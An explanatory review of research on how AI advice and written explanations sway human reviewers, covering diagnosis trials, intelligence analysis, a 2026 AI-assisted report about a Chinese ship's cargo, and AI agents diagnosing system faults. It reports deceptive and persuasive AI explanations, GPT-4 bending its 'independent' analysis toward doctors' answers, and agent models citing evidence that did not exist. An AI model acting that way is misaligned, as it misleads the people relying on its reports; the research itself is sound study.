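A reviewer can make the right decision for now but be too sure of it to look further. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated how often the models' answers were right.

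The researchers then matched each explanation to the model's own confidence, so that low-confidence answers came with less confident explanations. People's confidence moved closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Both improvements held for all three models, although people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. The researchers applied the matching rule to judgments they had already collected, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

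Marusich and colleagues instead measured people's confidence in their own decisions, and found that explanations made no substantial difference to how well that confidence tracked their accuracy. Participants learned the right answer after each case, which may have kept them from becoming overconfident.

Another experiment on confidence used AI judges instead of people. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts, and the same two models judged how far off each forecast was likely to be. They chose the right range of error 41.7% of the time when they had only the underlying figures and 39.2% of the time when they also had an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

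In a separate test, the explanations raised the AI judges' confidence, but so did text with no useful content. When the researchers gave the forecasting model abnormal inputs, the explanations also seemed to make the judges less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable. That would be a serious failure in a human reviewer, but the judges were two language models, and researchers would need to repeat the tests with people before drawing conclusions about human readers.

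The explanations in Marusich's experiment, even the extreme ones, supported predictions that GPT-4o had actually made. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), in which deliberately deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The propaganda-style texts in Marusich's experiment had only a modest effect, possibly because participants could compare GPT-4o's claims with the table on their screens, whereas a deceptive explanation can invent whatever facts would be most convincing.

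A chatbot may also be more persuasive than a single block of text, because it can answer objections. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less effect. These figures combine the influence of the recommendation with that of the arguments for it, so they do not show how much the conversation added.

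### When more explanation improves the work

Explanations sometimes make people more accurate. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) at a public art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. They also cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that older kinds of explanation, such as lists of the most important factors, often make people no more accurate than they are with a prediction alone. The benefit seems to depend on the task, as it did when Cohen and colleagues compared logic questions with visual puzzles.

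For *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) asked 75 intelligence analysts who specialized in satellite imagery to count the four-door cars in four blurry pictures, and an AI system suggested a number. Some analysts saw only that number. The others saw a table of statistics from six models, each with its own estimate, and had to work out which model fitted the data best. Analysts with the table made 3.9 errors on average, compared with 6.1 for those who saw only the number.

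The analysts with the table did not follow the AI system's suggestion more closely. Doing so would not reliably have helped them, because Hood had generated the suggestions at random around the right count. He suggests that they counted better because they worked harder. The table was also very different from a narrative, because it listed several possible answers with no argument for any of them. In the example Hood prints, the six estimates range from 4 to 26, so a reader could see at once that the models disagreed.

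Hood also asked the analysts how much they had relied on the AI system. Those who saw only the number reported more reliance than those with the table, although their actual reliance was about the same. The monograph's list of key findings reverses this, stating that people reported more reliance when they received more explanation. Either way, reported reliance did not match actual reliance, so an organisation that asks its reviewers how much they depend on AI may learn little about how much they really do.

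Only 47 of the 75 analysts finished, which seriously weakens Hood's evidence on accuracy. In a second experiment, 124 current and former analysts and editors looked for mistakes in written documents. Among those who could choose between the number and the table, 89% finished, compared with 45% of those who had no choice. Those who finished may have been unusually careful. People with the table again made fewer errors, but the monograph prints identical averages for errors and for self-reported reliance, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

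### Fewer ideas, or the wrong kind

Most of these experiments show little about whether people neglect alternatives, because they gave participants an answer or a set of options to judge and did not require them to think of others. An older experiment did ask people to produce their own ideas. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to list the topics discussed in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked unaided. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts in which it had labelled each paragraph. After each pair combined its lists, the unaided experts had 27 topics and the assisted experts had 12.

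The individual lists differed much less. The unaided experts found 14 and 21 topics, and the assisted ones found 14 and 12. Much of the gap appeared when each pair combined its lists, because the unaided pair kept every topic while the assisted pair reduced 20 different topics to 12. The assisted experts mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's suggestions instead of adding their own. All four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up little of the interviews.

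This looks like the result with the short fault tree, where people who saw only some causes of a breakdown failed to allow for the rest. But each group had two people, and they seem to have read different interviews, so the numbers may reflect personal habits or the interviews as much as the AI system's list.

Choi and colleagues then had the same experts assign the final topics to paragraphs in new interviews. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. Their agreement with GPT-4, on a scale that corrects for chance, averaged 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. They worked through 96 words a minute without the suggestions and 225 with them. The researchers attribute the higher agreement to anchoring. The suggestions clearly influenced the experts, but the researchers had no independent set of right answers to check whether the labels became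 worse. GPT-4 gave no arguments for its labels, so a persuasive narrative cannot explain the effect.

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised experiment with 305 MBA students. AI assistance led students to propose more alternatives, but their proposals had less strategic focus when they had that help while still defining the problem. This did not happen when the AI system helped only with generating and evaluating ideas. The researchers suggest that the AI system's early influence on how students defined the problem anchored everything they considered afterwards. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

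If they are right, counting the alternatives people list is not enough to detect the ones they neglect. An engineer whose AI report describes the payment failure as a software problem might list ten possible software faults, more than she would have thought of alone, and still not consider the disk.

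## Doctors who check AI diagnoses

A diagnosis, like a fault report, names one cause for a set of facts, and a lab test or the patient's later history often shows whether it was right. Researchers can therefore measure both how often a reviewer follows wrong advice and how many right answers she loses by following it. Medical researchers have also long studied premature closure. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites retrospective studies in which biases contributed to about three-quarters of real diagnostic errors. That figure may be too high, because investigators who know the right diagnosis can easily find a bias behind a wrong one, as Jervis argued about intelligence failures. Controlled trials avoid this problem by giving doctors cases with known answers and randomly assigning the help each doctor gets.

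### Errors planted in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that taught them to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

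Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

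These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 37 points in the cases that contained them. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The trial had no unaided group, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice, which the second group did not get in three cases. The researchers also did not compare advice with and without reasons. A wrong suggestion can greatly reduce doctors' accuracy even when no written explanation supports it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing suggested ratings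 that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Adding explanations to a biased AI's predictions does not reliably restore clinicians' accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with the predictions alone and to 63.9% with both predictions and explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

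### Skin photographs with and without reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) measured the effect of a written explanation separately. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI model, which was wrong about two of them.

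One group saw only the model's prediction and how confident it was. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 |
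| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. When the model was wrong, people were less accurate with the explanation than with only the prediction, by an adjusted 4.8 points (0.3 to 9.3). The prediction alone still lowered accuracy more than two-thirds as much as the prediction and explanation together.

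GPT-4V rarely described features that were not in the photograph. In one case, it mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma and cited the fact that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but abnormal harmless moles can have it too, which people without medical training had no way of knowing. The observation was roughly accurate but did little to distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole, much as the payment logs fitted a failing disk as well as a faulty update.

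Whether the explanation is worth having depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average change in accuracy is 13.4 × (1 − *e*) − 21.1 × *e* points with the written explanation and 8.6 × (1 − *e*) − 14.6 × *e* points with the bare prediction.

| AI error rate | Bare prediction | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 17% (as in the study) | +4.7 | +7.7 |
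| 25% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 40% | −0.7 | −0.4 |

People do worse with the bare prediction than on their own if the model errs in more than 37% of cases, and worse with the explanation if it errs in more than 39%. Below those rates, people are more accurate on average with the explanation than with the bare prediction, even though the explanation does more harm when the model is wrong. But if each correct answer lost to wrong advice does three times as much harm as each one gained does good, both kinds of help stop being worthwhile at an error rate of about 17%, which was the rate in the study.

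The calculation assumes that people respond to the advice the same way whatever the error rate, but research on automation bias makes this doubtful.

### Does expertise protect doctors?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in each photograph. The doctors got 11.5% right on their own. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points (16.8 to 34.9), and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. They did in this sample, but the difference from the written explanation could easily be due to chance.

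Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign of resilience. But the doctors got only about one case in nine right, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A doctor who copied the AI model's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected if they would have made a different wrong diagnosis unaided.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is somewhat better evidence that expertise helps. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI model was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (0.4 to 13.0). This measure is crude, though, because it also includes people who ignore the AI model and are bad at the task. Someone with an 11.5% chance of getting each case right without help will get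 two cases both wrong about 78% of the time.

The written explanations made doctors better at judging their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI help. Among the public, explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

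Specialists gained more from written reasons in another trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification of each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who read the argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone (5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

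They followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses more than 90% of the time and its wrong ones 30% of the time. Radiologists with the list of five were much worse at rejecting errors, and adopted the top diagnosis in at least 63% of cases when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. They cite research on fault trees like the one for the car that would not start.

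GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats, which may explain part of the argument's advantage. Its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it argued step by step, in 15 when it gave little or no explanation, and in 13 when it wrote a list. One extra right answer could account for up to five points of the argument's seven-point advantage. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the argument had no significant advantage, and radiologists with the list did about as well as those with the argument. In another analysis, which adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy, the argument still had an advantage.

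The trial is therefore moderate evidence that a written argument can help experts, and good evidence that it doesn't always mislead them. Radiologists know what else could produce the same shadow on a scan, so they can check each step of the argument. Cohen and colleagues' results with logic questions fit this explanation, since their participants could also check the AI system's argument.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

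Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to a language model helped 50 doctors diagnose written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

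That result led Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, to design a version of GPT-4 that compares its own diagnoses with the doctor's and criticises both. Seventy American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven of the doctors could read GPT-4's analysis from the start. The other 43 wrote down their own answers first, then gave them to GPT-4 with the case, read its response and decided whether to change anything.

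Doctors who committed to their own answers first scored 75% before seeing GPT-4's response and 82% after, a gain of 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). Doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85%. The 3.0-point difference between the groups could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that mattered most for treatment.

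Committing first therefore did not help in this trial, and it may have made the doctors' decisions worse. But GPT-4 scored 87% alone, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. Doctors usually gain by following such a good adviser, so independent judgment was unlikely to help much. Even so, among doctors who committed first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after the doctors read GPT-4's response.

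Having doctors commit first also biased GPT-4 towards their answers. The researchers had tried to prevent this by instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both together. In a sample of 29 cases, the list GPT-4 was meant to produce independently included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. Its recommended next steps overlapped completely with the doctor's in 52% of cases, compared with 24% without seeing the doctor's answers.

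The sample covered only two patients' cases, but the shift was large and fits language models' known tendency to agree with their users. A doctor who finds all her own diagnoses on the AI's list may take this as independent confirmation, although GPT-4 may have included them because she had suggested them. Software could prevent this by withholding the doctor's diagnoses from GPT-4 until it has analyzed the case.

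Making people decide first is one form of "cognitive forcing", or designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people made decisions about nutrition with an AI system's help. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. These methods reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and its explanation immediately. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding mental work.

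In a later test by Xu and colleagues, some participants judged each photograph before they saw the AI model's prediction and others afterwards. Everyone then made a second judgment. The order made no detectable difference to overall accuracy, for the public or for doctors. Xu and colleagues still recommend that people decide first, because more participants were deferential when the prediction came first. Among doctors who read written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher. But only about 19 doctors read explanations in each order, so the difference amounts to three or four people. The measure also counts doctors who were wrong for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

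Early advice can also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy when they saw them before forming their own hypotheses, but made little difference afterwards. If so, committing to a diagnosis first makes doctors less responsive to right advice as well as wrong advice. The value of committing first would then depend on the AI system's error rate, as the value of an explanation does.

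A colleague's wrong first opinion can be even harder to overturn than an AI system's. In breast screening, a second radiologist often checks the first one's reading of a mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares human and AI first readers. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the error came from the AI system. But the final decisions were less accurate with the AI system as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms.

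### Editing an AI-drafted report

Radiologists usually describe a whole scan in writing, and some hospitals now give them AI drafts to edit. These drafts resemble the engineer's two-page report more than a single diagnosis does. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write drafts for 20 chest scans and insert one to three errors in half of them. A qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on the scans, starting from either a draft or a standard template.

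The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors when the readers started from an AI draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference that could be due to chance. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. About 15 of the 30 AI drafts contained at least one planted error, but the 30 reports signed from those drafts contained about eight significant errors in total. The readers must have removed many of the planted errors, unless most were too minor to count as significant. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many the readers caught.

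The drafts were probably better than those of a real AI system, because GPT-4 based them on the findings in earlier radiologists' reports. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company. The template was also an imperfect comparison, because it described a normal chest. A reader who overlooked a tumour would leave a false statement in the report whether she had started from the template or from a draft that missed the tumour.

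Larger studies have mostly measured speed. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. With AI drafts, their average reading time fell from 34.2 seconds to 19.8, and they detected some kinds of abnormality more often. *GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* describes a hospital study of 23,960 X-rays in which reports took an average of 189.2 seconds without drafts and 159.8 with them.

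In a related study, Hong and colleagues found that radiologists approved a growing share of drafts without changes as the study went on. They interpret this as growing confidence in the AI system, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether that confidence was justified or whether the radiologists had begun to check less carefully.

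Radiologists miss some errors in reports even when finding them is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, left-right confusions, and other mistakes in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while less senior radiologists and trainees found 80.0%. GPT-4 found 82.7%. A radiologist editing a draft also has to interpret the scan, so she may have less attention for mistakes in the text.

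Findings that the AI system overlooks may be the hardest errors to catch. Acosta's software highlighted every abnormality that a draft mentioned, which would draw attention to a false alarm but not to a missing tumour. In a 2026 mammography study that didn't use written drafts, radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI system had missed a cancer, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI system missed the cancer, the radiologists found a median of 39% of cancers, compared with 71% when they worked without it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less.

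This is unusually direct evidence of premature closure, because the researchers measured how much people looked as well as what they concluded. The AI system gave no narrative, so the researchers did not test whether a draft that describes the breast as normal would make the effect worse, though it might.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* proposes a safeguard: radiologists examine the scan and record a first impression before they see any AI output. This would use up some of the time that AI drafts save. The median saving in Acosta's trial was 138 seconds per report, so if the unaided look added more than that, the draft would save no time overall.

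## The 2026 AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. An analyst had prepared the report with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A military commander who reads such a report rarely sees the documents and intercepts behind it, unlike a radiologist, who has the scan in front of her when she edits an AI draft.

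### What CNN's sources described

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the intelligence report, which circulated across the US military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN that the military planned to intercept it. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

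*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

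Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

### A wrong answer in a familiar format

The identification was a factual error, and it would have been false even in a one-line answer. The chatbot may have mistaken ordinary industrial parts for nuclear ones, since some parts, like Iraq's aluminium tubes, have both uses. This is a guess, because CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

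Even an accurate system will raise many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 ships an analyst asks about carry nuclear components, and that a chatbot flags 90% of those ships and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine ships with components and about 50 without, so a flagged ship has only a 15% chance of carrying them. If a second, independent check is equally accurate and also flags the ship, the chance rises to about 77%. Asking an AI system to rewrite the first finding as a formal report leaves the chance at 15%, however official the result looks. The military may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would have made the starting probability higher.

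Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This differs from fluency, because a reader who trusts a standard format is inferring something about how the text was produced. When people wrote such reports themselves, a finished one was a fairly good sign that an analyst had spent time with the evidence. An AI system can produce the same headings and phrasing in seconds from a single unchecked answer, so the format is now a weaker sign of careful work.

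The second use of AI may also have removed doubts. If the chatbot's first answer was tentative and the finished report was not, this was the same "layering" that occurred in the 2002 Iraq estimate.

Officials seem to have learned that AI had helped write the report only when they examined it. If other readers were also unaware, automation bias is a poor explanation for their reaction, because they thought they were trusting a colleague. It would better explain the analyst's behavior, since the analyst knew the answer came from AI. In most experiments on AI advice, researchers tell participants that a machine produced it, so the results may be weak evidence about readers who believe that a person did.

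### Anchoring or a missing check?

Anchoring best describes the stage when people accepted the finding and passed it on. The analyst adopted the chatbot's first answer as a conclusion, and the military then planned an operation around it. But to establish anchoring, an investigator would have to show that someone had good evidence against the answer and gave it too little weight. If the analyst never looked for such evidence, the error was premature closure instead.

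Premature closure seems more likely, because officials found the mistake by examining the intelligence behind the report. Someone with the same intelligence could presumably have found the mistake before the report circulated. An analyst who had asked what else the cargo might be would have had a reason to check that intelligence.

The officials who stopped the boarding did not anchor on the report's alarming conclusion. They abandoned it when they saw what it was based on, even though the operation was already under way. The CIA, by contrast, held to its view of the aluminium tubes through 18 months of objections. A claim about one ship's cargo may be easier to disprove than a theory about a country's intentions, and the prospect of boarding a Chinese vessel gave officials a strong reason to check the claim.

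Sending aircraft before the check was complete may have been reasonable, since a ship can sail out of reach and a commander can recall aircraft. Preparing and checking at the same time is sensible as long as someone is responsible for finishing the check before an irreversible step such as a boarding. According to Schuler, CNN reported that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Whether anyone makes the check in time may therefore depend on which office handles the report.

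We can't tell from the incident how much the written report added to the claim itself. In wartime, a one-line message that a ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons might have set off the same preparations. In the MIT Solve experiment, where the stakes were far lower, the recommendation alone produced most of the increase in agreement with GPT-4. The report's standard format could still have mattered if officers would have questioned a one-line message sooner.

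### The limits of the account

CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, whereas the history of the Iraq estimate comes from official inquiries that published their findings and could trace how a claim's wording changed from one document to the next. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but the statement that the episode "almost started a war" came from one person and is a judgment about what China would have done.

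CNN did not specify where the ship was bound either, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell how bad the chatbot's mistake was. Mistaking a precision pump for a chemical plant for one meant for a uranium plant would be understandable, since a human specialist might do the same. Mistaking furniture for centrifuge parts would suggest that the chatbot had invented its evidence. Guarding against the pump error would require a specialist's opinion, while guarding against the furniture error would require only a comparison with the manifest.

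The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. AFP reported that Central Command, which oversees US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply. On 22 September, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior senators had demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations. The senators warned that unreliable data and AI-generated falsehoods could lead to lethal mistakes.

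The chatbot's logs would be the most useful evidence for any such investigation because they could show what the analyst asked, how confident the answer was and what changed when AI turned it into a report. The wording of the question matters because language models tend to agree with their users. Asking whether the cargo could be nuclear components might have produced a different answer from asking what the cargo was. In the first case, the idea would have come from the analyst, and the chatbot's agreement would have made it seem better supported than it was.

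Even a complete investigation of this incident would not show how often AI-assisted reports are wrong. The story became news because the error was dramatic and someone caught it. To estimate an error rate, investigators would need a random sample of AI-assisted reports, including those that nobody had reason to question. They would also need a similar sample of reports written without AI for comparison.

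### What intelligence officers have argued

The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* has published several essays on how digital tools and AI affect analysts' work. They offer professional arguments, not measurements, but they help explain why readers might not question a report like the one about the ship.

One contributor argued in June 2026 that analysts, especially busy ones, may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The contributor also argued that AI influences analysts before it offers any conclusion, by shaping how they define the problem and which possibilities they consider, and that their job then shifts from interpreting the evidence to judging the AI system's interpretation. The INSEAD researchers suggested that a similar effect explained why early AI help left students' proposals less focused.

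The same contributor recommended that analysts label which parts of a report came from AI and describe their prompts, and that agencies keep logs and review mistakes. Readers of the ship report would have learned from such labels what officials apparently discovered only at the last moment. But a label may not be enough to make anyone check. Adding the word "Verify" to a cockpit aid's instructions made no difference to the students in Skitka's simulator. A record of the prompts and sources would probably help more, because a doubtful reader could see where to look.

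In *ai and expertise*, another contributor, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin, described intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and military planners cannot inspect an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to gather information and make sense of it. In the ship report, the analyst delegated again by handing part of the sense-making to a chatbot. A commander may know from experience how far to trust a particular analyst or office, but that experience is a poor guide if a chatbot has done the crucial part of the work without the commander's knowledge.

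In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argued that digital platforms that reward speed and easily read results can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it rarely produces an immediate error. If Edmondson is right, the ship incident is unusual, and most of the damage would be in reports that are a little shallower or more certain than they should be. Near-misses would not reveal this decline. Researchers could look for it by giving analysts the same evidence with and without AI and comparing their conclusions with a known answer. The closest measurement so far comes from the study of busy financial analysts, whose forecasts became less accurate after their data provider added an AI tool.

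The US military has strong reasons to act quickly. Officials told CNN that the country must not fall behind in AI in case it has to fight China, and a correct report is of little use if it arrives after a ship has escaped. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The Pentagon's principles also require its AI systems to be traceable and its personnel to use appropriate judgment. Speed conflicts with these principles when checking takes longer than the decision allows. But officials did check the ship report before the boarding, so a lack of time does not fully explain why nobody checked it before the aircraft took off.

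### The strike on the school at Minab

Another event in the war with Iran shows the danger of blaming AI too quickly. People at first publicly blamed AI for a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, but reporters later traced the strike to outdated data and missed warnings.

Blaming AI was itself a single-cause explanation, and it could have made the other causes harder to see. People who accepted it might have demanded restrictions on AI targeting software and left the outdated data in place, where it could mislead a human planner just as easily. Knowing about the data would lead them to ask who was responsible for updating it and why nobody acted on the warnings.

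The case against the chatbot is stronger in the ship incident, because CNN's sources described a specific mistake that officials found when they examined the intelligence. But "AI error" may be an incomplete explanation. The manifest may have been ambiguous, the analyst may have asked a leading question, or a supervisor may have approved the report without reading the evidence. A more accurate chatbot would make the false identification less likely, but it would not ensure that a supervisor checks the manifest for the next report.

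## AI-written investigations and the people who review them

In the ship incident, an analyst chose what to ask the chatbot and what to do with its answer. An AI agent can make many of these choices on its own. It is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser. After an alarm about failed payments, it can decide which logs to open, settle on a cause and write the report before any engineer has looked. If it stopped too early or overlooked a failing disk, the engineer who reads the report may catch the mistake or repeat it.

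Researchers have mostly studied AI-written investigations and human review of them separately. Some measure how well AI systems investigate, usually by having another AI system judge the results. Others observe people checking an agent's work, usually on tasks that don't involve finding the cause of a failure.

### Committing to one cause too soon

Large online services run as dozens of small programs that depend on one another, so a fault in one often sets off alarms in others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 300 records of faults in two such systems. Each model received the alerts and information about how the components were connected, and had to rank the three most likely causes and describe the route each fault could have taken.

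In some runs, the model received everything at once and answered immediately. In others, it looked up components one at a time, choosing each step after seeing the last result, or it wrote a plan and then followed it. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was not among the six, read about 3,000 records of these runs and marked 16 kinds of reasoning failure. The table shows how often it found five of these kinds.

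| | All at once | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed too early to one cause | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Kept a claim after contrary evidence | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Cited evidence that did not exist | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Claimed a cause without support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Relied on evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |

The researchers call the failure in the first row "anchoring" and define it as fixing on one hypothesis early and neglecting the others. This definition is closer to a mix of premature closure and neglect of alternatives, because it does not require the model to have underweighted contrary evidence. GPT-5 looked for models that considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or that planned to check several components but checked only one. It could apply the label only if the model had an opportunity to explore,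 which may partly explain the low figure for models that answered at once.

Early commitment was much less common than weak support. The typical flawed diagnosis named several causes with poor evidence for them. The task encouraged this by requiring three causes from each model, even when the model had grounds for only one or two. An AI report may therefore list alternatives only because someone asked for them.

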